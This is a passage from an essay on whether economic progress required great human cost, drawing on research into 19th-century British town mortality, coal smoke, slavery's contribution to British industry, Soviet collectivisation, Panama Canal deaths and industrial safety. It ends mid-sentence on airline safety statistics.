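Death records also include children who died before they were old enough to enlist. England and Wales began to register deaths nationally in 1837, and the returns show that people in towns died at much higher rates than people in the countryside. Davenport used the early returns to calculate life expectancy at birth in the central districts of seven large towns, and compared the results with later figures from the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney. Life expectancy in the country as a whole was around 40 in mid-century.

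| Town | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 37 | 36 | 44 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 43 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 |

Liverpool's life expectancy at birth was as low as 27 because, at the death rates recorded for 1838–44, nearly half of the children born there died before they were five, not because adults typically died at 27. The true proportion of children who died that young was probably somewhat lower, since many births went unregistered.

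Szreter and Mooney argued that rapid industrial growth made the big towns deadlier. They put life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people at only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and thought conditions improved from the late 1850s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that ratepayers in fast-growing industrial towns kept local spending low and neglected housing, vaccination and public works.

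Their life expectancy figures for the worst decades rest on very little data. The 1830s figure came only from Glasgow, and the 1840s figure only from Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool estimate, 25.7 years, used the deaths of a single year. The Manchester estimate, 25.3, covered only the built-up part of the district, while the later figures also covered outlying villages. The yearly death rate was 35 per thousand in the built-up part and 21 in the rest, so changing the boundary was enough to make life expectancy appear to improve. When Davenport kept the boundaries the same and used seven years of deaths, she got 27 for Liverpool and 28 for Manchester. The average for all seven towns was 33 in 1838–44 and still 33 in the 1860s.

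Davenport agrees that small children began dying at a higher rate in the 1830s, but finds the same rise in the countryside. In eight English parishes, some of them farming villages, an average of 76 in every thousand one-year-olds died before the age of five in 1825–37. In the districts around those parishes, the figure was 96 in 1838–44. For Morchard Bishop, an isolated parish in Devon, the figure rose from 48 to 86. Stockholm had a similar rise in the 1840s, although its economy and population had hardly grown.

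Davenport thinks scarlet fever was a major cause. Its bacteria seem to have become far more dangerous around 1830 and milder again after about 1870. In the 1860s scarlet fever caused 14.8 per cent of deaths between the ages of one and four in England and Wales, and by the 1890s only 2 per cent. But it can hardly be the whole explanation, because at the 1860s rate it would account for about 14 of the 96 deaths per thousand, while the increase was 20. Davenport suggests that denser and better-connected settlements also spread infection.

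Davenport was still defending her position against Szreter and Mooney in 2021, in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*. Nobody has comparable data for England's largest towns before 1838, so those towns may have become deadlier just before the figures begin. But her argument about the 1840s is stronger than theirs, and the trend also spread to rural Devon and Stockholm, which is hard to attribute to Lancashire ratepayers.

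Towns had also been much deadlier before industry. In the middle of the eighteenth century, between 300 and 400 of every thousand babies born in London died within a year. By 1850 the rate in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than in small market towns a hundred years earlier. National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, partly because doctors learned to prevent smallpox. It then stopped improving until the 1870s, as more people moved to towns, which were still deadlier than villages.

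### Coal smoke

Smoke was one urban danger that came directly from industry, but nobody measured air pollution systematically in the 1850s. *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates each district's pollution from which industries it had and how intensively those industries used coal. A district full of ironworks would score higher than one full of tailors.

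Industrial districts might also have had poorer people, more infections and more dangerous jobs, so Beach and Hanlon used wind direction to help separate the effect of coal smoke on death rates from these other causes. A district downwind of a major coal-burning area received its smoke without having its factories. The Economic History Society's *EFFECTS OF COAL-BASED AIR POLLUTION ON MORTALITY RATES* reports that places just downwind of such areas had higher mortality. Poverty and infection can spread to neighbouring districts too, but there is no particular reason for them to follow the prevailing wind.

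Beach and Hanlon estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in coal use, roughly the difference between an ordinary district and a distinctly smoky one, raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent in 1851–60. Industrial coal use explains about a third of the excess mortality in urban areas in their data. In the most polluted places, such as Manchester and Sheffield, it cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent. In Manchester, where life expectancy was about 30, that is a year and a half or more.

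These results are compatible with Davenport's because she is trying to explain why child deaths rose and fell over several decades, while Beach and Hanlon explain why some districts were deadlier than others in the same decade. Smoke and infection also made each other worse. In a study of a century of London fogs, Hanlon found that polluted fog accounted for at least one death in 200, and that measles and tuberculosis increased its effects. In another paper, Hanlon found that the growth in coal use between 1851 and 1900 lowered the country's life expectancy by at least 0.57 years. Life expectancy rose anyway, so other improvements must have outweighed the effects of the smoke.

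### How long the harm lasted, and whether it was necessary

The downturn after the adoption of farming is the longest and the least certain. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described a recovery that took about 6,000 years. If much of the change in height was genetic, the damage to health was smaller and its length is unknown. The bones are therefore consistent with Manheim's ten thousand years of worse health but don't establish it. The rise in British child mortality is much better documented and lasted about forty years, from about 1830 to 1870. The urban penalty lasted until the 1930s, when people in British towns began to live as long as people in the countryside.

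As with wages, averages cannot show whether the harm was necessary, but its causes offer some clues. Scarlet fever is the clearest case. If the bacteria became more dangerous on their own, and killed children in economically stagnant Stockholm too, then British cotton mills did not require those deaths. Ships and trade helped spread the disease, but manufacturers gained nothing from its becoming more lethal.

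Coal smoke has a closer connection with industry, since in 1850 factories had no practical way to do without coal. They could have burned less of it for the same work. Hanlon, in *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, found that heavy coal use slowed the growth of employment in British cities between 1851 and 1911, and that plausible improvements in efficiency would have made the country substantially more urban. If he is right, much of the smoke was holding growth back as well as killing people. (More people would then have lived in towns, with the other dangers of town life.)

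Infection among early farmers is more likely to have been a necessary cost. People who depended on crops had to live near their fields, usually with animals and neighbours close by, and they knew nothing about germs. But even if settled life made more disease unavoidable, it did not determine how much children's growth would suffer, since people in some regions took up farming and stayed as tall as their ancestors.

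## Estimates of growth without slavery or forced industrialisation

Slaveholders profited from slavery, and Stalin took peasants' grain to feed the workers building his steelworks, whereas mill owners gained nothing from scarlet fever. Because people used coercion to get richer or to industrialise faster, slavery and forced industrialisation are the hardest cases for anyone who denies that progress needed great human cost. Economists have modelled economies without the coercion to estimate how much it contributed.

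A counterfactual growth model is a set of equations for how people produce, trade and save. Economists choose the numbers in it so that it reproduces a real economy, such as Britain in 1833. They then change one thing, solve the equations again and treat the difference as the effect of the change. This estimate covers only what is in the equations. If cheap cotton encouraged someone to invent a better loom, a model that holds inventions fixed leaves out that effect. The estimate also depends on the baseline, the imagined history that replaces the real one. An economist who removes a slave plantation from a model has to decide whether paid workers take it over, its owner builds a mill in Lancashire instead, or the land stays empty.

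### Slavery and British industry

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. Ships took British goods to West Africa, enslaved Africans to the Americas, and sugar, tobacco and cotton back to Britain. Williams thought merchants put the profits of this "triangular trade" into British industry, which needed large sums to build factories.

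Many economic historians replied that the profits were too small. By the usual estimates, slave trading earned about 0.5 per cent of Britain's national income. Eltis and Engerman (2000), in *The Importance of Slavery and the Slave Trade to Industrializing Britain*, found that sugar growing and the slave trade were not particularly large next to other British industries. But owning plantations was more profitable than shipping captives. The historian Barbara Solow put the profits from slaveholding at around 5 per cent of national income, or roughly 80 per cent of all domestic investment. History Workshop's *Slavery, Coerced Labour and the Development of Industrial Capitalism in Britain* points to other connections, namely the guns that British makers supplied for slave raids and colonial wars and the metalworking skills they developed in making them. It accepts that guns for the slave colonies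 cannot explain the whole advance in metalworking.

*Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) compares places within Britain, because too many other things were changing at the same time to isolate slavery's effect from national totals. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it awarded slaveholders £20 million, about 5 per cent of national income. The people they had enslaved got no compensation and had to go on working unpaid for up to six years. The slaveholders' compensation claims show how many people each of them owned and where each of them lived, and the paper uses these records to map slavery wealth across 849 small areas of England and Wales. Areas with more of it had fewer farm workers, more manufacturing workers and more cotton mills.

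That could simply mean that people in prosperous places bought plantations. To rule this out, Heblich and colleagues used the wind at sea, because they needed something that changed slavery wealth but had no other effect on local industry. When poor winds slowed an Atlantic crossing, water ran out and disease spread. Ten extra days at sea raised the death rate among the captives by 2.3 percentage points, or eight more deaths on a ship carrying 350 people. The deaths cut the traders' profits, and traders who had bad voyages were more likely to quit. After five voyages, over a third of the owners whose voyages had below-median mortality stayed in the trade, compared with less than a fifth of the others.

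Heblich and colleagues then used family trees to trace where the traders' families came from. Places with links to luckier traders had more slavery wealth by 1833 and also had more industry. They estimate that doubling the number of enslaved people owned by an area's residents raised its number of cotton mills in the late 1830s by about 62 per cent. The lucky and unlucky places had similar property values in 1086 and 1334, before Britain entered the slave trade, which supports the method. But the main estimate uses the voyages of only 169 traders. When Heblich and colleagues predicted deaths from the weather alone, the effect on the earliest mills, those of 1788, became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

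Adding up local effects doesn't give the national effect, since a mill in one place may take workers and money from another. To estimate the national effect, Heblich and colleagues built a model in which investors can put money into local industry or colonial plantations. Having both options raises the return on saving, so investors accumulate more capital, and some of it goes into British factories. Closing off the plantations lowers the return, and the country ends up with less capital.

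In the model, Britain's national income in 1833 is 3.5 per cent higher with slavery than without it. Capitalists' income is 11 per cent higher and British workers are about 3 per cent better off, while landowners lose just under 1 per cent. In the places most involved in slavery, income is more than 40 per cent higher. These figures exclude the welfare of the enslaved.

Heblich and colleagues describe the 3.5 per cent as around a decade of growth, which is correct because income per person was then growing by only 0.3 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the economy would have made up the difference in three and a half years.

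The estimate also depends on how much plantations earned, which Heblich and colleagues inferred from the compensation payments. They assumed that enslaved people had a market value 2.5 times the compensation, that a plantation was worth three times as much as the people on it, and that owners earned a 10 per cent annual return. If the return was only 5 per cent, the gain to Britain would be roughly half as large. Changing other parameters gives a gain of between 1 and 4 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because the model holds prices fixed and so leaves out any benefit from cheaper sugar and cotton. It also leaves out the use of plantations as security for loans, which may have helped some owners build factories sooner.

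Even so, a finding that slavery sped up growth does not show that growth needed it. In the model, Britain without slavery is about as rich in 1833 as the real Britain was in the early 1820s, when it already had steam engines and thousands of power looms. Heblich and colleagues say that their results do not suggest slavery was essential. Their comparison removes the plantations altogether. If planters could have hired free workers at a wage they could afford, Britain would have kept some of the profits, and the part that depended on coercion would have been smaller than 3.5 per cent.

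Slavery could have mattered through the supply of cotton as well as through profits. By the 1850s enslaved people in the American South were growing most of the cotton for Britain's mills. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008), in *Made in America?*, estimated what Britain would have lost if it had hardly been able to trade with North America and the Caribbean. They modelled the world as Britain, North America and everywhere else, and cut North America's land, labour and capital to a twentieth of their actual size. In this scenario, British welfare was less than 2 per cent lower in the 1760s and 1.6 to 3.6 per cent lower in the 1850s.

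The range for the 1850s depends mainly on how easily the mills could have used cotton from elsewhere. If other cotton had been almost as good, British output of cotton textiles would have fallen by only 2 per cent, but if it had been a poor substitute, output would have fallen by 15 to 18 per cent. The American Civil War gives some idea of which is more realistic. When American supplies collapsed in the early 1860s, India, Egypt and Brazil sharply increased their exports to Britain, but the mills still suffered. Brazil still had slavery, so cotton from outside the United States was not necessarily free of it.

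Trade as a whole was much more important. Clark and colleagues estimate that if Britain had been cut off from nearly all its trading partners, its income per person would have risen by only 5 per cent between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of 45 per cent. They conclude that an industrial revolution did not require colonies, though Britain's did require foreign markets. They acknowledge that they may underestimate the losses, because a smaller cotton industry might also have produced fewer inventions.

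### American cotton

Slavery in the United States grew enormously after a labour-saving invention. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, removed the sticky seeds from short-staple cotton, the kind that grew well inland, far faster than people could by hand. Planters could now sell much more cotton, but people still had to pick it by hand, so cheaper cleaning increased the demand for pickers, just as cheaper yarn had increased the demand for weavers in Britain. The weavers earned more for a time, whereas planters met their need for pickers by buying enslaved people. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Slave traders and migrating planters moved about a million of them from the older states to the new cotton lands, often separating parents from their children.

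The cotton gin did not require slavery, since it would have cleaned cotton just as well if paid workers had picked it. It is harder to know whether paid workers would have picked as much. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) uses the records of 142 plantations to show that the amount an average picker gathered in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862.

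The historian Edward Baptist argues that intense coercion drove the increase, and he defended this view against his critics in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015). On his account, overseers weighed each person's cotton in the evening, whipped those who had picked less than their quota, and raised the quotas of those who met them. His term for this, "whipping-machines", appears in the full title of his 2016 chapter *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*. The economists Olmstead and Rhode mainly credit new varieties of cotton. Breeders and planters spread plants whose bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, were larger and opened wider, so pickers could empty them faster.

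Violence can explain a fourfold rise only if it became harsher or more effective over those sixty years. A commenter on *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), a post on the early American history blog The Junto, objected that Baptist had no good evidence of such a change. Baptist answered that planters had adopted a new system around 1800. He cited survivors' accounts and argued that the picking records were also evidence, since planters would otherwise have had little reason to keep them. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, raised two other objections. First, Caribbean sugar planters had used a very harsh gang system before 1800 with little or no growth in output per worker. Second, picking rates varied widely by the 1850s, with many people picking well below the average, which is hard to reconcile with planters everywhere managing their pickers closely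 and scientifically.

Olmstead and Rhode have the better explanation of the increase. Seeds changed in ways that made picking faster, and Baptist's evidence for a new quota system doesn't show how much of the rise the quotas caused. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode also accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence. But coercion still mattered. Enslaved people who could pick faster couldn't go home early or ask for more money, as free pickers might have, so their owners could take the whole improvement as extra cotton.

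In 1880, fifteen years after slavery ended, Southern farmers harvested more cotton than in 1860. This is imperfect evidence about free labour, because many growers were sharecroppers, who paid their rent with part of the crop and were often trapped by debt and threatened with violence. But it shows that the cotton industry could grow beyond its pre-war size without slavery.

Slavery may also have held back the places that allowed it. The economist Gavin Wright argues that it helped finance Southern banks and railways but discouraged planters from developing labour-saving farm machines. Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode compared land on either side of the border between free and slave states, and reported that legal slavery had reduced rural population density from 1790 to 1860. Francis (2025), in *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border*, could not replicate their results and found a statistically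 significant negative effect only from 1840. He suggests that slavery may have helped the Southern frontier move west. If so, its effect on growth could have been positive at first and negative later, and an estimate for one date would not apply to another.

### Was Stalin necessary?

The Soviet Union industrialised very fast. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012) report in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* that between 1928 and 1940 the share of workers in agriculture fell from 74 to 54 per cent and output per person rose by 80 per cent. Stalin achieved this partly by forcing peasants onto collective farms and taking their grain at prices the state set. Many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, harvests collapsed, and in 1932–33 a famine killed between five and nine million people. In its campaign against the kulaks, or better-off peasants, the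 state exiled or, in the worst cases, executed another five or six million. Police records list about 682,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone.

In a 1962 essay in the magazine *Encounter*, the economist Alec Nove asked, "Was Stalin really necessary?" He thought a small party could hardly avoid harsh coercion if it wanted to keep power in a peasant country and industrialise it within a few years. But he did not think this required the worst of what Stalin did, or that the party had to set itself that goal. The question mattered outside Russia too, because the five-year plans inspired several generations of scholars of economic development, as VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation* notes.

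The most favourable modern estimate of Soviet growth comes from Robert Allen, whose work on British wages gave Engels' pause its name. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), he argued that the Soviet Union grew faster than almost any other poor country of the time, with Japan the main exception. Planners poured investment into heavy industry and gave factories ambitious output targets. They also kept lending to factories that lost money, which let managers hire peasants whom a profit-seeking firm would not have employed. Allen thought tsarist Russia's growth had depended on high wheat prices and a railway boom, and would probably have slowed even without a revolution.

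Allen also simulated a Soviet Union that kept the investment drive but did not collectivise farming. Peasants in this version continued to sell their grain freely, as they had in the 1920s under Lenin's New Economic Policy. Industry grew nearly as fast as it did with collectivisation. Allen admired much of the Soviet growth record, but he found that collectivisation, which led to the famine, had added little to it.

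Cheremukhin and colleagues are more critical of Stalin. Their method, which they set out in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2014) and published in a journal article in 2017, starts from an imaginary economy in which nothing stops workers from moving to wherever they add most value. They measure how far the real economy was from this ideal. The gap, or "wedge", between industry (M) and agriculture (A) has three parts, which they multiply together:

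wedge = [(U_M ÷ p_M) ÷ (U_A ÷ p_A)] × [(p_M × F_M ÷ w_M) ÷ (p_A × F_A ÷ w_A)] × [w_M ÷ w_A]

Here U is the benefit to consumers of one more unit of a good, F is the output that one more worker adds, p is the price and w is the wage. Each part equals 1 in the ideal economy. Rationing in the shops would change the first part. The second part compares the value of what workers add with what they are paid. If one more factory worker adds goods worth 300 roubles but earns 100, and one more farm worker adds goods worth 100 and earns 100, the second part is 3, which suggests that factory owners are keeping output low and prices high, as monopolists do. Rules that keep peasants in their villages would change the third part.

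For Russia before 1913, Cheremukhin and colleagues found a wedge as large as a 1,050 per cent tax, most of it from the second part. This fits what historians know about Russian business, in which founders of a joint-stock company needed special permission from the tsar, and cartels in iron, steel, oil and coal set prices and divided up sales. After 1928 the wedge shrank, probably because Soviet planners ordered factories to produce as much as they could. But total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, was below its pre-war trend in both farming and industry almost every year.

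In a 2013 working paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues projected the Tsarist economy forward to judge whether Russians were better off. They measured productivity and the wedges for 1885–1913, then assumed that productivity would have kept growing at the same rate and that the wedges would have stayed the same. From these assumptions, they used the model to calculate what Russians would have produced and consumed from 1928. They compared the results with actual Soviet consumption up to 1940 and with a projection for later years.

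Stalin's policies caused an estimated loss equal to 24 per cent of consumption in 1928–40 and an estimated gain of 16 per cent after 1941. The gain arises because by 1940 the Soviet Union had more workers and capital in industry than it would have had if Tsarist trends had continued. For an average consumer born in 1928, the estimated net effect is a loss of 1 per cent.

This last figure depends heavily on how much the model discounts the future. On a rough calculation, the loss and the gain average out at minus 1 per cent only if the first thirteen years get a little over two-fifths of the weight, which implies a discount rate of just over 4 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, those years would get about an eighth of the weight, and the average would be a benefit of about 11 per cent. The gain is also less certain than the loss, because it rests on assumptions about peacetime growth after 1940,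 when the Soviet Union was about to fight a devastating war.

Neither version accounts for the people who died. The model assumes an average consumer who lives through both the bad years and the good ones, but a child who starved in 1933 had no later consumption to offset the loss. Cheremukhin and colleagues say their figure leaves out the harm done by repression. Consumption per person can even rise after a famine, since fewer people share the food.

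The result also depends on the baseline. Cheremukhin and colleagues compared Russia with Japan, which before the First World War was about as poor and also largely agricultural. Japan industrialised between the wars without collectivising its farms, and Stalin's record looks considerably worse if Russia could have followed the same path. That is a demanding comparison, since few poor countries did as well as Japan. Japan's path also had victims, because its army occupied Korea and invaded China.

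In their 2014 paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues instead kept Tsarist Russia's other problems and removed only the distortion they attribute to monopolies. Manufacturing output in this version was at least a third higher than in the Soviet Union, and farm output was a quarter higher during the famine years. If the model is right, the useful part of Stalin's programme was an expansion of industry that competition could have achieved without collectivisation. But removing monopolies would have been harder in practice than in the model. The tsars distrusted independent business, and the model does not cover who would have been both willing and able to break up the cartels.

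Allen's baseline leads to the opposite result. If Tsarist growth was about to slow, as he believed, extending its trend to 1940 overstates how well Russia would have done without Stalin. Nobody can observe how Russia would have developed after 1913 without war or revolution, so this disagreement will probably last. It affects how much credit Soviet industrial policy deserves more than whether the famine was necessary. Even Allen, who gives that policy the most credit, found that industry could have grown nearly as fast without collectivisation.

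The strongest remaining defence of Stalin's programme is that its heavy industry helped the Soviet Union defeat Germany. Equitable Growth's *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, a comment on the 2013 paper, calls the heavy industry at Magnitogorsk, a steel city that Stalin built in the Urals, "a priceless asset for the world come World War II". Consumption figures do not capture this benefit. A richer Russia that made more cloth and fewer tanks might have lost the war, and millions more people might have died. This supports building steelworks early, but Allen's simulation suggests that the Soviet Union could have built most of them while still buying grain from the peasants.

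## Same technology, different death tolls

The growth models relied on a hypothetical Britain without plantations and a hypothetical Russia without collective farms. Other harms can be tested more directly, by comparing real places or periods that used the same technology but had very different death tolls. If one country can run railways with a third as many deaths as another, then the technology did not require two-thirds of the second country's railway deaths.

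The comparison can mislead if the technologies are less alike than they look and the deadlier version was also cheaper or faster. It also shows only that the deaths were unnecessary, not that people at the time knew how to prevent them.

### The Panama Canal

A French company under Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, started digging across Panama in 1881 and gave up in 1889. The United States took over in 1904 and opened the canal in 1914. The French wanted a canal at sea level and the Americans built locks, but they dug through the same jungle with dynamite, dredges and steam excavators, and both faced yellow fever and malaria.

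William Gorgas, the army doctor in charge of sanitation for the Americans, estimated in *Sanitation in Panama* that 200 of every 1,000 employees died each year under the French and 17 under the Americans. With an average American workforce of 39,000 over ten years, the difference came to 71,370 lives, which he credited his department with saving.

The American death rate is fairly well documented. The yearly returns in Gorgas's *Report of the Department of Sanitation of the Isthmian Canal Commission* (1914) add up to 5,855 deaths among employees between 1904 and 1913, or about 15 per thousand a year. Gorgas's figure of 17 seems to be a simple average of the ten yearly rates, which gives too much weight to the years with few workers. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Panama Canal Took a Huge Toll On the Contract Workers* puts the official toll slightly lower, at 5,609, and notes that many historians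 think that is too low.

The French rate is much less certain. Frederick Treves, a British surgeon who toured the works in 1907, wrote in *Preventive Medicine at Panama* (1908) that the number of French deaths was not known. *Marine Review* (1909) reported 1,232 deaths in 1884 among about 18,000 employees, or 70 per thousand, roughly a third of Gorgas's rate. Over the five years from 1884 to 1888, a workforce of 15,500 would have had about 5,400 deaths at the *Marine Review* rate and 15,500 at Gorgas's.

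Gorgas had good reasons to think that the French hospital records missed many deaths. Contractors had to pay a dollar a day for each employee in hospital, so they probably sent few. White employees also stayed away, because people who went in with a broken leg often caught yellow fever there and died. But a high French death toll also made Gorgas's work look better. If the lower rate is right, the Americans would have lost about 27,000 people at French death rates, 21,000 more than they did. Gorgas may therefore have overstated the number of lives saved by a factor of more than three, but the French death rate was much higher than the American one on either estimate.

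The main difference was what doctors knew about mosquitoes. The French had built a good hospital at Ancon, outside Panama City, and its gardeners stood the plants in pottery rings filled with water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in thousands of these rings near the wards, and 1,200 patients died of yellow fever at the hospital. In 1897 Ronald Ross, a British army doctor in India, found the malaria parasite in mosquitoes. Three years later a US Army board under Walter Reed showed in Cuba that another kind of mosquito spread yellow fever.

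Even with this knowledge, Gorgas began with a method that did not work well. He had helped rid Havana of yellow fever and thought fumigating houses had done it. In about a year, his staff fumigated every building in Panama City three times, using 120 tons of insect powder and 300 tons of sulphur, but people still fell ill. Removing the mosquitoes' breeding places seems to have mattered more. Inspectors covered or removed water barrels and poured oil on puddles, and engineers gave the towns piped water. The last case to originate on the isthmus was in May 1906. Marine Review reported that only 83 people had died of yellow fever since the Americans arrived.

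Malaria was harder to control because its mosquitoes bred all along the route. Gorgas's crews dug about 1,600 miles of drains, cut the grass around buildings and offered workers free quinine, a drug that kills the parasite. *The Panama Canal*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the malaria death rate among employees fell from 11.59 per thousand in November 1906 to 1.23 in December 1909.

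Death rates also differed within the American workforce. In 1906, according to Treves, 17.5 per thousand white employees died, compared with 53 per thousand black employees, most of whom came from the Caribbean. Pneumonia was the leading cause of death. Treves thought black people were especially liable to it and suspected their habit of sealing their cabins at night, but he noticed that they also caught it in the well-ventilated houses on the isthmus. By 1913, as the Americans dug the later part of the canal, the two rates had fallen to 6.8 and 8.8. People's constitutions cannot have changed that much in seven years, so living and working conditions are a better explanation. The rates may also have fallen partly because there were fewer newcomers, who were more vulnerable to local diseases.

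### American and British railways and coal mines

The United States and Britain both had railways and coal mines around 1900, and both knew how to run them. Mark Aldrich, an economist and former federal safety investigator, compiled these death rates per thousand workers a year:

| Work | Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 1890–94 | 3.29 (anthracite), 2.52 (bituminous) | 1.61 |
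| Coal mining | 1900–04 | 3.13 (anthracite), 3.53 (bituminous) | 1.28 |
| All railway work | 1889 | 2.67 | 1.14 |
| All railway work | 1901 | 2.50 | 0.89 |
| Train crews | 1889 | 8.52 | 4.26 |
| Train crews | 1901 | 7.35 | 2.21 |

American railway workers were nearly three times as likely to die at work as British ones in 1901, and the gap had grown since 1889. Aldrich attributes this partly to American law, under which an injured worker had to sue and usually lost if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that families received compensation for only about half of the workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Employers therefore had little financial reason to prevent accidents.

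The law cannot explain the whole gap, though. English judges introduced the fellow-employee defence in 1837, and Parliament only partly removed it in 1880. Britain did not have a general compensation law for dangerous industries until 1897, when its mines and railways were already much safer than American ones.

Aldrich also points to how American railways were built and run. They crossed long distances with little traffic, so their owners built them cheaply and used few signals, which led to more collisions and derailments. They also carried mostly freight. Men stepped between moving freight cars to couple them and climbed along the roofs to brake the train.

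Coupling is the best example of a risk that companies could remove without giving up the railway. By the late 1880s they could buy automatic couplers, and air brakes that worked on long freight trains. Some companies began installing this equipment because it raised both productivity and safety. In 1893, after the first federal accident statistics showed how many men were dying, Congress made it compulsory. Deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per thousand train crew in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901, almost the same as the British rate of 0.74.

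Among train crews, deaths from coupling and braking, the risks that the law addressed, fell from 4.98 to 2.81 per thousand, while deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54. Those other causes included collisions, which better couplers did not prevent. Aldrich writes that the risk to train crews had fallen dramatically by 1900, but this is true only of coupling and braking.

Coal mines are harder to compare because the technology was not quite the same. British companies mined deep, expensive seams, packed the empty space with waste rock to hold up the roof, and kept miners close together where supervisors could watch them. American coal was plentiful and near the surface. American companies left pillars of coal to support the roof, and their miners worked in separate rooms with a lot of blasting. This method produced more coal per worker, so the two countries' death rates differed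 less per ton than per worker. For example, if an American miner dug twice as much coal as a British one, a death rate 2.8 times as high per worker would be only 1.4 times as high per ton. Some of the extra deaths were therefore tied to a method that made coal cheaper. But that method doesn't explain why the death rate in American bituminous mines rose by 40 per cent in ten years while the British rate fell by a fifth.

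### Making accidents expensive

It is hard to tell whether Britain's early factory laws reduced accidents. In 1844 Parliament required textile mill owners to fence dangerous machinery, but the same law introduced accident reporting, so there is no reliable earlier figure for comparison. Later totals rose partly because Parliament extended the rules to more industries. American records for the nineteenth century are not much better. The earliest systematic survey of workplace deaths that the CDC cites for the twentieth century covered a single Pennsylvania county, where 526 workers died in the year to June 1907.

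The effects of workers' compensation are easier to follow. In 1908 Congress limited the defences railways could use in court, and the company's cost for a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed laws that made employers pay for injuries at fixed rates, whoever was at fault. Large companies began to guard their machines and set up safety departments. In steelmaking, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and injuries fell by nearly three-quarters. Injuries in manufacturing as a whole fell by 38 per cent between 1926 and 1939.

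It also helped that fewer workers were new to their jobs and that electric motors replaced many of the exposed belts and shafts that had carried power from steam engines. But differences between companies support Aldrich's argument in *Safety First* that American employers had neglected safety partly because accidents cost them so little. Small firms, which paid much the same insurance premium however many people they injured, improved less than large ones, even though electrification and a settled workforce would have helped them too.

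### White phosphorus matches

Match manufacturers had a safer alternative to white phosphorus, their most dangerous ingredient, for decades before most governments made them switch. White phosphorus matches, made from the 1830s, lit easily on any rough surface, but the phosphorus fumes gave some workers "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone rotted away, and some of them died. By the mid-1840s doctors had described the disease, and chemists had made red phosphorus, a much less toxic form. A Swedish company was selling safety matches made with it by 1855.

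Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Britain's ban took effect only in 1910, and the United States imposed a prohibitive tax on them from 1913. British factories therefore kept using white phosphorus for 55 years after a safer match went on sale.

The manufacturers' best defence was that the two products were not equivalent. A safety match lit only on the specially treated side of its box, and many customers wanted one that would light anywhere. In 1898 two French chemists used another phosphorus compound to make a safer match that did. It was available 12 years before the British ban and 15 years before the American tax. Even before that, Finns and Danes had managed with safety matches since the 1870s, so the earlier harm in Britain was for the sake of a small convenience.

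### How people learn from failures

Nobody had a safer substitute ready when the first boilers burst or the first airliners crashed. Engineers made these technologies safer by trial and error, which has four steps. First, something fails and leaves evidence. Investigators then collect the evidence while it is fresh. Next, they identify the cause by ruling out other explanations, preferably by experiment. Finally, someone changes the design or the rules and makes sure others adopt the change. This process requires people who survive the failure and can act on it, which matters for the later question of extinction.

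Boilers on American steamboats often exploded in the 1820s and 1830s, and the causes were at first hard to determine because an explosion destroyed much of the evidence. Some engineers believed that water touching overheated metal released hydrogen, which then exploded. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to test such theories. Its experimenters found no support for the hydrogen theory, and in 1836 they recommended regular inspections and better materials.

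Acting on the findings took much longer. An 1838 law required inspections but barely specified what inspectors should check. In 1852 Congress limited boiler pressure on passenger steamboats and required pressure tests and licences for engineers. Even then people broke the rules. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded steamboat with a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. The federal law didn't cover factory boilers. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for them in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and mechanical engineers agreed on a national code in 1914.

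The process was faster in aviation. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed all 35 people aboard. The navy recovered wreckage from the seabed, and engineers put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore from the corner of an opening, where tiny cracks had been growing with every flight. Manufacturers strengthened later aircraft and tested them for this kind of metal fatigue without needing crashes of their own to learn about it.

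Over the decades, many such corrections made flying far safer. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, the MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated how many times passengers boarded a commercial flight for each passenger who died in an accident or attack. MIT's *Study* (2024) gives their results:

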